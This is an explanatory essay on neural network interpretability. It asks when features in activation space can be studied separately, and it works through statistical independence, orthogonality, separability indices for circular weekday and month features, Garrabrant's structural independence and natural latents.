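# When parts of a neural network's internal representation can be studied separately

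## Splitting a network's internals into parts: basic terms and a worked example

Interpretability is the study of what trained neural networks compute internally and how those computations lead to their outputs. A neural network passes its input through a series of layers, and each layer turns the numbers it receives into a new list of numbers. Engineers choose the training procedure but not what the individual numbers come to mean, so researchers split a layer's list into parts, try to give each part a meaning (such as past tense or positive sentiment), and study the parts one at a time.

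That last step needs a justification because, if the effect of one part depends on the state of another, studying the part alone gives a result that holds only for the states the researcher tested. Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025) observed in *From Isolation to Entanglement* that researchers usually judge parts in isolation, under implicit independence assumptions that may fail in practice. The word "independence" also covers several properties, and a network can have one of them without another.

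### Activation vectors, features and subspaces

An *activation vector* is the list of numbers that a network computes at one layer for one input. The numbers are the coordinates of a point in the *activation space*, which has one dimension for each entry in the list. Researchers often call a single entry a neuron.

A *feature* is a direction in activation space, or a small group of directions, together with how strongly it is present, treated as one unit. A *concept* is a variable specified by a human, such as tense. A feature may represent a concept, but it does not have to. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) wanted to allow for features that people do not understand yet, such as a chemical structure that a protein-folding program might discover before chemists do.

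The meaning of "feature" varies considerably. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) lists neurons, linear directions and circuit nodes among the things called features, each with its own assumptions. In *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases*, an informal note from June 2022, Olah leaned towards defining features as whatever independent units a representation splits into. That makes features separable by definition, because a part that wasn't independent wouldn't count as a feature. Under the weaker definition, a direction plus a strength, separability can be tested.

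A *subspace* is the set of all vectors formed by combining a few chosen directions. One direction gives a line through zero, and two give a plane. A concept with several values, such as the domain of a text (news, science, fantasy), may need more than one direction. Subspaces need not line up with neurons. Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026) point out in *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest* that a rotation can spread two separate subspaces over every neuron in a layer, so a neuron that responds to two functions is poor evidence that the network has mixed them.

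### Reading and changing the parts

A *linear probe* is a weighted sum of the entries of an activation vector. A researcher fits the weights on labelled examples so that the sum predicts a concept. A good score means that the information is present at that layer, but not necessarily that later layers use it. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) date the heyday of probing to 2016–2019 and warn that researchers still have to consider carefully what they can conclude from the mere presence of information.

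A *sparse autoencoder* (SAE) is trained without labels. Its encoder turns the activation vector into a much longer vector with few nonzero entries, and its decoder approximates the original by adding up one direction for each nonzero entry. Training favours accurate reconstruction and few nonzero entries. The resulting directions are candidate features, which someone must then interpret.

*Steering* means changing a feature's value while the network processes an input, for instance by adding a multiple of the feature's direction to the activation vector. The later layers then run on the altered activations. *Ablation* means removing a component or subspace, usually by setting it to zero or to its average, and recording which abilities get worse. Saha and colleagues, for example, multiply the activation vector by an invertible matrix that separates it into three blocks, one for each of two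 functions and one for everything else. They then set one block to zero and apply the inverse matrix.

### What an analyst gains from separate parts

Olah explains the motive most clearly in his note, where he compares a network to a compiled computer program and its activations to the program's memory. That memory has an astronomical number of possible states, so a programmer reverse-engineering the program divides it into variables that can be understood one by one. Someone analyzing a network needs to divide its activations in a similar way. For example, twenty features that are each on or off have 1,048,576 joint states, but if each feature can be understood alone, twenty descriptions are enough.

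The saving depends on what Elhage and colleagues call *decomposability*, which means that activations split into features whose meaning does not depend on the values of the other features. They rank this as the most important property they discuss, ahead of whether features are directions.

The question is much older than this field. In *The Architecture of Complexity*, Herbert Simon (1962) asked why scientists can so often successfully treat something very complex, such as a star or a cell, as a simple unit. One of his illustrations is a safe with ten dials of 100 settings each. A blind search for the combination would take about 50 billion billion tries on average. If a defect makes each dial click at its correct setting, a burglar can set the dials one at a time, which takes about 500 tries on average.

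Few real systems divide into parts as neatly as a safe whose dials each click at the right setting. Simon called a system *nearly decomposable* if interactions within its parts are much stronger than interactions between them, though the latter are not zero. His example is a building perfectly insulated from the outside. Good insulation separates the rooms, and thin partitions divide each room into cubicles. In Simon's made-up table of heat-flow rates, neighbouring cubicles in the same room exchange heat at a rate of 100, and cubicles on either side of a room wall at a rate of 1 or 2. If the cubicles start at random temperatures, each room settles to its own temperature after a few hours, almost regardless of the temperatures in the other rooms. After a few days the whole building is at one temperature, and a single thermometer per room is enough to describe that slow change.

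In general terms, each part behaves approximately independently of the others in the short run, and depends on them only in an aggregate way in the long run. Simon acknowledged that only a tiny fraction of conceivable systems have this property, and the smaller the cross-wall rate required, the fewer qualify, but he thought that nature contains plenty of them. He also had to loosen the definition to allow for exceptions such as household consumption, which is strongly linked to most other sectors of an economy.

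Two features of the building do not carry over to a neural network. First, the building's walls are visible, whereas an activation vector is a single undivided list. (Simon noted that strongly interacting parts mostly sit close together in physical systems, but that nerve cells and telephone wires are exceptions.) Second, every cubicle has its own thermometer, so a reading taken in one room does not partly reflect the temperature of the next. In a network, a measurement of one part may partly reflect another.

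### Independence, mutual information and orthogonality

Two variables A and B are *statistically independent* if, for every pair of values a and b,

P(A = a, B = b) = P(A = a) · P(B = b).

Knowing one then tells an observer nothing about the other. *Mutual information* measures how far a pair falls short of this:

I(A; B) = Σ P(a, b) · log₂ [ P(a, b) / (P(a) · P(b)) ],

where the sum runs over all pairs of values. The unit is the bit. The result is zero exactly when A and B are independent, and for two fair on/off variables it reaches its maximum of 1 bit when one determines the other.

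*Orthogonality* is a relation between directions. Two vectors u and v are orthogonal if

u · v = u₁v₁ + u₂v₂ + … + uₙvₙ = 0.

For vectors of length one, u · v is the cosine of the angle between them, which is 0 at 90 degrees, 0.5 at 60 degrees, and 1 when they coincide. The formula for independence uses only probabilities over inputs, while the formula for orthogonality uses only directions. Researchers easily confuse the two, and a small example helps to distinguish them.

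### Two variables in one vector

Let A and B each be 0 or 1 with equal probability. A could be past tense and B positive sentiment. A layer stores both in the activation vector

h = A·u + B·v,

where u and v have length one. This is the two-feature version of the additive model that Elhage and colleagues studied and that Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, use to define their terms. Suppose that the later layers produce one output meant to report A, y_A = h · u, and one meant to report B, y_B = h · v.

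**Case 1, correlated variables.** The directions are orthogonal, but A equals B on 90% of inputs, so the variables are far from independent, sharing 0.53 bits of a possible 1. The network still stores them completely separately. Reading h along u returns only A, and adding u to h raises y_A by 1 without changing y_B. However, an analyst could mislabel a direction. Reading along v predicts A correctly 90% of the time, so someone who found v first could label it "past tense" and then find that steering it does not change y_A. In a sample of 100 inputs, only about ten would reveal the mistake.

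**Case 2, overlapping directions.** Now A and B are independent, but u and v stand at 60 degrees. Reading along u gives

h · u = A + 0.5B,

which takes the values 0, 0.5, 1 and 1.5 for the four combinations. Adding u to h raises y_A by 1 and also raises y_B by 0.5, so the intervention is not selective. Ablating everything along u wipes out y_A and cuts B's contribution to y_B from 1 to 0.75, because v lies partly along u. Yet the effects still add up. Adding u and v together raises y_A by 1.5, exactly the sum of what the two do separately. Mueller and colleagues found this combination of additive but unselective effects when they steered SAE features in two language models, though the cause there need not be the same.

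The overlap can also be corrected. The vector w = (4/3)u − (2/3)v satisfies w · u = 1 and w · v = 0, so a reading along w returns A alone, but it amplifies any random noise in h by about 15%. A threshold at 0.75 on the original reading would also recover A. When there are more features than dimensions, which is called superposition, no set of linear readings can cancel every overlap at once.

In both Case 1 and Case 2, the readings along u and v have a correlation coefficient of 0.8. The correlation comes from the data in Case 1 and from the angle between u and v in Case 2. An analyst who knows only the coefficient cannot tell the two cases apart.

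**Case 3, a product.** The variables are independent and the directions orthogonal, but the later layers produce a single output, y = (h · u)(h · v) = AB. Probes for A and B both work perfectly, but A's effect on the output depends on B. Starting from A = B = 0, switching on either variable alone leaves the output at 0, while switching on both raises it to 1. Averaged over inputs, switching A from 0 to 1 raises the output by 0.5, although the effect on any single input is either 0 (when B is off) or 1 (when B is on). Ablating either variable makes the output zero for every input, so ablation can't distinguish their roles.

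| Criterion | Case 1: correlated | Case 2: overlapping | Case 3: product |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B are statistically independent | no | yes | yes |
| u and v are orthogonal | yes | no | yes |
| Reading along u gives A alone | yes | no | yes |
| Adding u leaves the output for B unchanged | yes | no | no separate output |
| Joint effect equals the sum of separate effects | yes | yes | no |
| Ablating u leaves the output for B intact | yes | no | no separate output |

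### Varying, being stored and acting separately

Whether A and B *vary* separately depends on the inputs. Rebalancing the data in case 1 so that A equals B only half the time makes the variables independent without changing any weights. The same network can therefore pass this test on one collection of text and fail it on another, and the evidence comes from observing many inputs.

How separately the network *stores* them depends on the layers up to and including the one under study, because those layers fix u and v. The data may have shaped these directions during training, but after training they are the same for every input. The evidence for separate storage comes from the angles between the directions and the values read along each one.

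Whether A and B *act* separately depends on the later layers. In case 3, replacing the multiplication with two linear outputs would give A and B separate effects, even with the same activation vectors. Likewise, in case 2, the overlap between u and v does not interfere with the outputs if the later layers read along w and its counterpart for B. Learning how the parts act requires intervening on one part, measuring what changes, and repeating the measurement with the other part in a different state.

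An analyst does not always need all three. A monitor that flags when A is present needs a clean reading of A, which the product in case 3 does not prevent. Someone who wants to switch A off without changing the rest of the network's behaviour needs separate action. In case 3, even a perfect probe would not have revealed the problem.

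## Statistical independence between features

The worked example above gave each variable one direction, but some concepts seem to need more. In language models, the activation vectors for Monday to Sunday lie roughly on a circle, in calendar order, and a circle takes two dimensions. An analyst who finds the plane containing such a circle has to decide whether it holds one feature or two.

Engels, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are Linear*, proposed a statistical rule. A feature with several dimensions is *reducible* if it splits into two statistically independent features, or into two features that never occur together. Otherwise it is *irreducible*, and an analyst has to study it whole. (The 2025 conference version has the more exact title *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*. A circle needs two dimensions but still lies in a plane,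 which is an ordinary linear subspace.)

### Separable features and mixtures

Over a set of inputs, a feature f with several dimensions produces a cloud of points, one for each input on which it is active. The definition lets the analyst rotate and shift the cloud and then divide its coordinates into two groups, a and b:

Rf + c = (a, b),

where R is a rotation (or reflection) matrix and c is a constant vector. The feature is *separable* if some rotation and division give

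p(a, b) = p(a) · p(b),

which is statistical independence applied to a and b. It is a *mixture* if some choice gives

p(a, b) = w · p₁(a) · δ(b) + (1 − w) · p₂(a, b), with 0 < w < 1,

where the two terms cover regions that don't overlap. The symbol δ(b) means that b is exactly zero. On a fraction w of inputs, then, the points lie in a flat slice with fewer dimensions, and on the remaining inputs they lie somewhere else.

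Engels and colleagues use the language of the current word as an example of a mixture. If English, French and German each have their own direction, only one of the three is active at a time, so each can be studied alone without losing anything. Their example of a separable feature is the latitude and longitude of a place. Both are present whenever the text names a place, so the pair is not a mixture, but if neither number predicts the other, there is no reason to treat them as one object.

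Activations are noisy and samples are finite, so real features never meet either condition exactly. Two indices measure how close they come. The *separability index* is the smallest mutual information over all permitted ways of splitting the feature:

S(f) = min I(a; b).

A low value means that the feature nearly splits into independent parts. The *ε-mixture index* is

M_ε(f) = max P( |v · f + c| < ε · √E[(v · f + c)²] ),

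where the maximum runs over all vectors v and constants c. In two dimensions each choice of v and c describes a straight line. The formula puts a narrow band around that line, with a half-width of ε times the typical distance of the points from it, and gives the share of points inside. A high value means that many points lie almost on one line.

### Why a circle does not split

Points spread evenly around a circle of radius one have coordinates x = cos θ and y = sin θ. The coordinates are uncorrelated because the average of xy = ½ sin 2θ is zero. They are still strongly dependent, because y must be 0 when x = 1, and must be 1 or −1 when x = 0. Rotating the axes only adds a constant to θ, which leaves the distribution unchanged, so every other pair of perpendicular coordinates is just as dependent. The circle isn't a mixture either, since a straight line meets it in at most two points, which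 have probability zero.

For a Gaussian distribution, some rotation always makes the coordinates uncorrelated, which also makes them independent. If the variance is the same in every direction, every rotation does this, so testing for independence can show that a split exists but can't identify a unique one.

The result for the circle depends on having points all the way around it. Suppose a model stored the four seasons as equally frequent points at the corners of a square. If the axes are parallel to the sides, each coordinate takes two values and all four combinations are equally common. The coordinates are therefore independent, and the definition splits a cyclic concept into two yes/no variables. Seven equally frequent points at the corners of a heptagon do not split this way, and their separability index is 1.95 bits. But a line through any two corners contains 2/7 of the points and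 misses the other five, so the heptagon is a mixture by the strict definition. It counts as hard to reduce only under the softened index, where it scores 0.29 with ε = 0.1, compared with about 0.22 for the continuous circle.

### Estimating the indices

In two dimensions, a single angle determines the rotation, so Engels and colleagues try 1,000 angles. They centre and rescale the cloud of points and, for each angle, calculate the mutual information from the share of points in each cell of a 40 by 40 grid. The lowest value is their estimate of S. In their synthetic examples, they take a value of half a bit or more as a sign that a feature is probably not separable.

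The best line for the mixture index is searched for by gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts v and c in whichever direction raises the score. Each point is either inside the band or outside it, so a tiny change to v or c usually leaves the score unchanged and doesn't show which direction would raise it. The edge of the band is therefore blurred at first and gradually sharpened over 10,000 steps.

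Both estimates are biased. Even when two variables are independent, a finite sample fills the cells unevenly, and the formula counts this unevenness as shared information. If all 1,600 cells are in use, the excess is about 0.11 bits for 10,000 points and 0.011 bits for 100,000, by the standard approximation. The estimator does not correct for this. The search for a line can also stop before it reaches the best one, which makes M too low. Both errors make a feature look harder to split than it is, and the first is worst for rare features with few examples. Taking the minimum over many angles and using coarse cells have somewhat the opposite effect.

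The estimate of mutual information also depends on the size of the cells. On a perfect circle, the true mutual information is infinite because knowing x narrows a continuous y down to two values. Each halving of the cell width therefore adds about one bit to the estimate. Noise in real activations keeps the true value finite, but estimates are comparable only when they use the same grid.

### Weekdays and months in GPT-2 and Mistral

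Engels and colleagues used sparse autoencoders (SAEs) to find candidate features. An SAE needs more than one direction to cover a circle. In a toy test with ten directions available, the SAE spread them around the circle and used a few at a time, but where each one pointed was arbitrary. A circle should therefore appear as a group of similar directions, and an analyst who interpreted those directions separately would be describing arbitrary arcs.

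"Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear" sorts about 25,000 sparse autoencoder (SAE) directions from layer 7 of GPT-2 small into 1,000 clusters and examines roughly half of them by eye. Three clusters formed circles in the right order: days of the week, months, and years of the twentieth century. In Mistral 7B, an SAE with 65,536 directions gave about 2,700 clusters. Inspecting about 2,000 of these revealed days and months again, but no other feature that was both interpretable and clearly irreducible. The paper leaves open whether such features are rare or its method misses them.

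The GPT-2 weekday cluster has a separability index (S) of 0.95 bits and a mixture index (M) of 0.475 with ε = 0.1. It is less reducible than most of the other clusters, but its mixture index is well above the 0.29 of an ideal heptagon. One likely reason is that the radius varies with how strongly the feature is active, giving a shape that has been described as a cone and leaving some points near the centre. The clusters can be ranked by S × (1 − M), averaged over several planes per cluster. The weekdays then come 9th of 1,000, the years 15th and the months 28th. Combining the two indices differently moves the months to 105th and barely changes the other two ranks. The indices are good for narrowing down the clusters, but a person still has to look at the plots to identify the circles.

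*Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues, 2026) traces the circle of months to a symmetry in text, where how often two months appear together depends only on the interval between them. The paper proves that this symmetry produces the circle in word-embedding models, which assign one vector to each word, and finds that the predictions match large language models. *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry* (2026) extends the argument to other symmetries and derives a spherical arrangement for celestial objects. A circle may also be only part of the shape. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026) shows the months rising and falling along a third dimension as they go around, which a two-dimensional index misses.

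### Whether models calculate with the circle

A circle in the activations does not necessarily affect the output. Engels and colleagues tested this with prompts such as "Two days from Monday is" and "Four months from January is". Llama 3 8B answered 29 of 49 weekday prompts and 143 of 144 month prompts correctly, and Mistral 7B answered 31 and 125. GPT-2 has circles for both weekdays and months, but it answered only 8 and 10 correctly, about what guessing would give.

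For the two larger models, they fitted a linear map from the activation vector at the starting day or month to a position on a circle. They then moved that position to a different day and set the rest of the activation vector to its average. In early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as replacing the whole layer with activations from a prompt about that day. The plane they had found earlier with the SAE also worked. Using it in layer 8 of Mistral lowered the model's score for the old answer relative to the new one by an average of 2.01, compared with 2.58 for a plane fitted to the task itself. When they placed the activation at arbitrary points in the plane, the model's answer depended mainly on the angle.

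These experiments show that the plane encodes the starting day and that later layers use this information. They provide less evidence about whether those layers use the plane as an irreducible unit, because every intervention set both coordinates at once.

They also leave open how the model does the arithmetic. In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) found that Llama 3.1 8B adds ordinary numbers and then converts the sum into a month, rather than turning the starting position around the circle by the right number of steps. To find the month six months after August, it adds 6 and 8 to get 14, and later layers convert 14 into February. The addition takes place in layer 18, while a circle for the resulting month appears reliably only in layers 22 to 25. When the researchers copied the relevant subspace from such a prompt into a plain addition problem, the model output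 the predicted sum, or that sum plus 100, in over 60% of cases and never named a month. Sums of 9 and 21 stayed distinct, even though both lead to September.

The two sets of results are compatible because Engels and colleagues changed the month that goes into the calculation, and the circle can supply that month without being used in the addition. But their claim that the circles are the fundamental unit of computation in these tasks seems too strong, at least for Llama 3.1, the only model Feucht and colleagues examined.

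The same study also found the opposite case, where the network computes dependent features separately. Feucht and colleagues traced most of the addition to 28 neurons, about 0.2% of those in the layer's feed-forward block. Setting them to zero cut accuracy on plain addition from 95% to 24%. The neurons form groups, and each group tracks the sum on a circle with its own period, such as 2, 5 or 10. A number's last digit determines whether it is odd or even, so the period-10 and period-2 features are strongly dependent. Even so, different neurons compute them and write the results in orthogonal directions.

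Engels and colleagues acknowledge that their definitions are "purely statistical and not intervention based". They considered an alternative, under which a subspace is reducible if later layers can process its parts separately and the summed outputs still give the same answers. They rejected it because it requires choosing a task and a set of prompts, whereas the statistical definitions can be used to search a model without either. This is a fair reason to use statistics to find candidates, but a statistical result is still not evidence of how the model uses a subspace. Mueller and colleagues likewise conclude that correlational measures cannot establish that steering a feature will affect only one concept.

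### Seven points or a ring

If the weekday feature is a continuous ring, positions between Monday and Tuesday should be meaningful. Engels and colleagues found some evidence of this in Mistral, where "very early on Monday" shifted the activation towards Sunday and "very late" shifted it towards Tuesday.

In *Spokes, not a Ring*, Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026) reproduced the shifts in Llama 3.1 8B but doubt that interpretation. Naming a clock time moved a weekday by at most 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days are 44 to 60 degrees apart. Unrelated phrases such as "very rainy" moved it about as far. Of the variation due to clock time, 99.8% lay outside the weekday plane. Steering halfway towards the next day changed the model's predicted time by less than 0.02 hours, whereas an equally large push along an early-to-late direction outside the plane changed it by one to two hours.

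Prompts that expressed doubt about the day, such as "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday", moved the activation towards the centre of the circle rather than around it, so the gaps between weekdays did not represent doubt either. When Gupta and colleagues steered around the circle at layer 2, the output changed little near each weekday and quickly in between. Steering at layer 28, close to the output, gave a smoother response, which may explain why earlier experiments suggested that the representation was continuous.

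This is good evidence that the seven weekday names occupy seven separate states, but it covers only those names. Engels and colleagues had found that Mistral represents "weekend" between Saturday and Sunday, and "winter" between December and January. Concepts that vary continuously may also behave differently. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026) reports that outputs change smoothly as the researchers steer along curved features, in tasks such as naming colours and describing temperatures. Gupta and colleagues left colour for future work.

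The difference between seven exact points and a ring is awkward for the definition, because only the points form a mixture. It matters less in practice. Reducing the seven points means splitting off a line through two of them, say Tuesday and Friday, and nobody would want to study that line separately. The plane remains the sensible unit to study, even if it is reducible under the strict definition.

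### Correlated concepts and the choice of data

Correlation between concepts is a more serious problem, because coordinates that represent neither concept can score better on both indices. In case 1 of the worked example, tense (A) and sentiment (B) share 0.53 bits when read along their own directions. Rotating the axes by 45 degrees, so that one coordinate follows A + B and the other A − B, reduces the shared information to 0.47 bits, the minimum over all angles. The rotated axes also score better on the mixture index, because 90% of the points lie exactly on the line A = B.

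The test finds the right split when the text is rebalanced. The latitude and longitude example also depends on the data, because the places people write about cluster on a few continents, so one coordinate partly predicts the other.

In the 2024 version of their paper, Engels and colleagues describe an activation vector as a sum of irreducible features, any set of which must be mutually independent on the inputs where they are all active. They drop that requirement in the 2025 version but keep their test for whether a single feature is reducible, which still relies on independence in whatever data the analyst supplies.

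Experiments by Gupta and colleagues on web text show how much the data can matter. They took 49,678 short excerpts ending in a weekday and projected the activations into the weekday plane. Points for the same day scattered by 0.65 of the circle's radius, not much less than the distance of 0.90 between neighbouring days. They then replaced the weekday in each excerpt with each of the other six and subtracted the average of the seven versions. The scatter fell to 0.23, and the points formed seven clean clusters. Most of the original scatter had come from the preceding words, which shift all seven days together. An index computed on the raw excerpts would therefore indicate a much less distinct shape than one computed after the subtraction, for the same model and the same words.

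Analysts can rebalance or centre the data only for influences they already know about. Structural independence is a stricter condition that requires two variables to remain independent even if the frequencies of their underlying causes change.

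## Structural independence and mediating variables

An analyst must specify what the causes are before asking whether two variables share one. In Judea Pearl's theory of causal inference, one starts with a list of variables and their joint distribution, then infers which variables could have caused which. Garrabrant (2021), in *Temporal Inference with Finite Factored Sets*, pointed out that the conclusions depend a good deal on that list. For example, a doctor who misidentifies a symptom starts from the wrong variables, and the mistake affects all the later reasoning. The problem is harder for an analyst studying an activation vector, because the vector comes with no list of variables.

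Garrabrant therefore starts with only the set of possible outcomes. A variable is any way of sorting the outcomes into groups. A *factorization* is a collection of variables, each with at least two groups, such that every combination of their values picks out exactly one outcome. For example, if the outcomes are 00, 01, 10 and 11, the first and second bits form a factorization. Either bit also forms one with the *xor* of the two bits, which is 1 when they differ and 0 when they match. The only other factorization is the trivial one, a single variable with four values. The set alone gives no reason to prefer any of these factorizations.

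### Factors, histories and the main theorem

Garrabrant, Wache and colleagues (2024), in *Factored Space Models*, recast the theory in the language of probability. The sample space is a Cartesian product,

Ω = Ω₁ × Ω₂ × … × Ωₙ,

so each outcome is a list with one entry from every factor. The *background variable* Uᵢ returns the i-th entry. The theory considers only distributions under which the background variables are independent of each other:

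P(ω) = P(ω₁) · P(ω₂) · … · P(ωₙ).

The factors represent separate sources of randomness, such as separate coin flips. A variable Y is *derived* from X if Y is a function of X. Every variable on the space is derived from the background variables, and a sum like U₁ + U₂ counts as a variable just as U₁ does.

The *history* of a variable X, written H(X), is the smallest set of factors whose values fix the value of X. Two variables are *structurally independent* if their histories have no factor in common:

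H(X) ∩ H(Y) = ∅.

Conditioning makes this more complicated, because a piece of information can tie together factors that were separate. If someone flips two coins and reveals only that they matched, the first coin now gives away the second. The definition handles this with an extra requirement. Let C be the set of outcomes that remain possible. A set of factors J *disintegrates* C if

C = C_J × C_rest,

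which means that any entries for J that occur in C can go with any entries for the remaining factors that occur in C. For the matching coins, C = {00, 11}, and the first coin alone fails the requirement, because a 0 in first place cannot go with a 1 in second. The history of X given C is the smallest set of factors that both fixes X within C and disintegrates C. Here the history of the first coin contains both coins. X and Y are structurally independent given Z if their histories are disjoint for every value of Z. (Garrabrant's earlier name for this was "conditional orthogonality", which has nothing to do with right angles between directions.)

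The main theorem connects histories to statistics by showing that X and Y are structurally independent given Z if and only if they are statistically independent given Z under every distribution that makes the factors independent. The easy direction is that variables drawing on separate random sources cannot carry information about each other. The converse is harder to prove but more useful to an analyst, because it means that a shared factor always produces a statistical dependence under some setting of the factor probabilities.

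### Where causal graphs fail

The usual tool for such questions is a causal graph, which has a node for each variable and arrows from causes to effects. A rule called *d-separation* lets us work out from the arrows which variables must be independent given which others. Ideally, the graph's d-separations exactly match the independences in the data, but Garrabrant and colleagues show that generally no graph achieves this when some variables are functions of others.

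Their example starts with a list of numbers X = (X₁, …, Xₙ). Let Y be the mean of the list, and let Z = Y + N, where N is independent noise. If Y is known, the full list gives no further information about Z. If the list is known, the mean gives no further information about Z, because the list determines the mean. But the list and the mean together do carry information about Z. No graph can represent all three facts through d-separation, because d-separation obeys the intersection axiom, under which the first two facts would make Z independent of the list and the mean jointly. The natural graph, with arrows from X to Y and from Y to Z, fails to represent the second fact. An older extension of d-separation, made for nodes that are functions of their parents, also fails to handle this case.

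Histories correctly capture all three facts. The factors here are the noise and the entries of the list. Given the list, the mean is constant, so its history is empty. Given the mean, the history of Z contains only the noise, and the history of the list contains only entries of the list. When nothing is known, the history of Z contains all the factors.

Similar variables appear in interpretability. Every activation in a network is a function of the input, and a linear reading of a feature is a weighted sum of a layer's entries, just as the mean is. A single graph of neurons, features and outputs therefore contains variables that determine one another, and an analyst can't rely on d-separation to find which are independent. Research on causal abstraction avoids this problem by keeping the detailed and simplified variables in separate models, with a map between them.

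### A balanced dataset that hides a shared cause

Consider two-sentence product reviews. Let U₁ be 1 if the first sentence is positive, and let U₂ be 1 if the reviewer changes tone between the sentences. Treat these as independent factors. Now define

X = U₁ and Y = U₁ xor U₂,

so that X records whether the first sentence is positive and Y whether the second one is. The history of X is {U₁} and the history of Y is {U₁, U₂}. They share U₁, so X and Y are not structurally independent.

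Whether X and Y are statistically independent depends on how often reviewers change tone. If they do so half the time, the second sentence is positive half the time whether the first is positive or negative, so the mutual information is zero. If they change tone 30% of the time, so that P(U₂ = 1) = 0.3, the second sentence is positive in 70% of reviews with a positive opening and in 30% of the others. The mutual information is then 0.12 bits if positive and negative openings are equally common.

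Writing p for P(U₁ = 1) and q for P(U₂ = 1), the general result is

P(X = 1, Y = 1) − P(X = 1) · P(Y = 1) = p(1 − p)(1 − 2q).

This is zero only if q is exactly one half or X never varies. In the square of possible values of p and q, independence holds only on the line q = 1/2 and on the two edges where X never varies.

Garrabrant and colleagues prove that this is typical. If two variables are independent throughout even a small region of factor probabilities, they are structurally independent. This is because the difference on the left of the equation is a polynomial in the factor probabilities, and a polynomial that is zero throughout a small region is zero everywhere.

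An analyst who builds a balanced dataset, with equal numbers of all four combinations of X and Y, sets q to one half, regardless of how often the tone changes in ordinary reviews. Features that track X and Y will then pass a test of statistical independence because of how the analyst picked the reviews.

Retesting on reweighted data helps only if the weights change the right factor. Varying the share of positive openings changes p but leaves q at one half, so X and Y stay independent at p = 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9, and the independence looks robust. Garrabrant and colleagues confuse the two factors in their version with two coins. They make the first coin slightly unfair and conclude that it is no longer independent of the xor, but that requires the second coin to be unfair. An analyst who doesn't know which factor matters should vary all the candidates widely. At q = 0.51, X and Y share only 0.0003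 bits of information, about the average that chance alone would produce in a sample of 2,500 reviews.

Selection can also cause the opposite mistake, making independent factors look dependent. U₁ and U₂ are structurally independent, but if a website displays only reviews whose second sentence is positive, every displayed review has either a positive opening or a change of tone, but not both. Among the displayed reviews, each factor therefore determines the other.

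The two kinds of independence also differ when an analyst has more than two features. At q = 0.5, X is independent of U₂ and of Y, yet U₂ and Y together determine X exactly. Ciphers depend on this property, since the key and the scrambled message together determine the original message, but either one alone gives no information about it. Structural independence rules this out, because a variable that shares no factor with either of two others shares none with the pair. An analyst therefore only has to check pairs. For 1,000 features there are 499,500 pairs, far fewer than the number of possible groups.

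### Choosing the factors and finding the histories

All of this assumes that we know the factors. If the reviewer had instead chosen the tone of each sentence independently, X and Y would be the factors and would be structurally independent, while "change of tone" would only be a description derived from them. The two accounts produce identical data when every bit is fair.

Unequal probabilities can single out one factorization. With p = 0.4 and q = 0.3, U₁ and U₂ are the only independent pair among U₁, U₂ and Y, so only one division of the four outcomes into two factors fits the data. Garrabrant uses this kind of reasoning to infer the order of causes. X comes before Y, in his sense, because X's history is contained in Y's. However, the number of factorizations to search grows quickly. A set of 8 outcomes has 1,681 factorizations, and a set of 16 (only four bits) has about 182 billion.

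The obvious choices of factors are of little use for a language model. If the whole input is one factor, every feature that varies has the same history, so no two are structurally independent. If each word is a factor, the theory's basic assumption that factors are independent fails, because the words of a text depend heavily on each other. Activations late in the text can also depend on every earlier word, so most histories would overlap. The informative factors would be the causes behind the text, such as its topic and the writer's opinion, but an analyst has to guess those. The criterion seems most usable on synthetic text, where the analyst fills in a template and knows the factors because they chose them.

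Even when the factors are known, finding a feature's history can take many comparisons. A factor belongs to the history of a feature if changing that factor alone ever changes the feature. One example proves that it belongs, but proving that it doesn't by testing requires trying every setting of the other factors, which for twenty yes/no factors is 524,288 comparisons. Samples can therefore show that two histories overlap, but not that they are disjoint. The network's design can sometimes show that they are disjoint. For example, in a language model that reads from left to right, no activation depends on later words.

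Garrabrant and colleagues' method for turning a causal graph into a factored space has a similar drawback. It preserves all the graph's independences, but it needs one factor for each combination of values that a node's direct causes can take, so a node with ten yes/no causes needs 1,024 factors.

The definition also ignores the size of an effect. A factor that shifts a feature by one part in a million counts as much as one that switches it on and off. Nearly everything upstream in a trained network has some slight effect, so if histories were computed exactly, almost every feature's history would probably include almost every factor. The restriction to finite sets matters less. Computers store activations at limited precision, so the set of possible activation vectors is finite, though very large, since a single 16-bit entry can take up to 65,536 values.

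These may be some of the reasons why the theory has not been put into practice. *Factored Space Models* mentions an interest in neural network interpretability but does not develop it, and it contains no experiment on a trained network.

### Natural latents

Most features of a text probably share at least one cause, such as its topic. Two parts of a representation that share a cause may still be separable once that cause is known. Wentworth and Lorell (2025) studied this situation in *Natural Latents*. They asked when two models of the same observations must have a latent in common, where a *latent* is an unobserved variable that a model uses to explain its observations.

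Their definition has two conditions. A latent Λ *mediates* between the parts X₁, …, Xₙ if the parts are independent once Λ is known:

P(X₁, …, Xₙ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) · … · P(Xₙ | Λ).

It is *redundant* if each part on its own is enough to determine it:

H(Λ | Xⱼ) = 0 for every j.

In this formula, H stands for entropy rather than history. It is the average uncertainty, in bits, that remains about Λ once Xⱼ is known. A latent that meets both conditions is a *natural latent*. The standard example is the temperature of a gas. The temperature can be determined from any sizeable chunk of the gas, and the detailed states of two distant chunks are independent once the temperature is known. Simon's rooms affected one another in the long run only through an aggregate, and mediation is one way to make that idea exact.

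Mediation requires a latent to contain enough information, while redundancy limits how much it can contain. A latent can satisfy the first condition by containing far too much, as X₁ does, or the second by containing nothing, as a constant does. A natural latent is both the smallest mediator and the largest redundant variable.

Any mediator Λ determines any redundant variable Λ′. In the case of two parts, X₁ and X₂ are independent given Λ. Since Λ′ is a function of X₁ and also a function of X₂, it is independent of itself given Λ. Only a constant is independent of itself, so Λ′ is constant once Λ is known. A natural latent is both a mediator and redundant, so any two natural latents determine each other and differ only in how they label their values.

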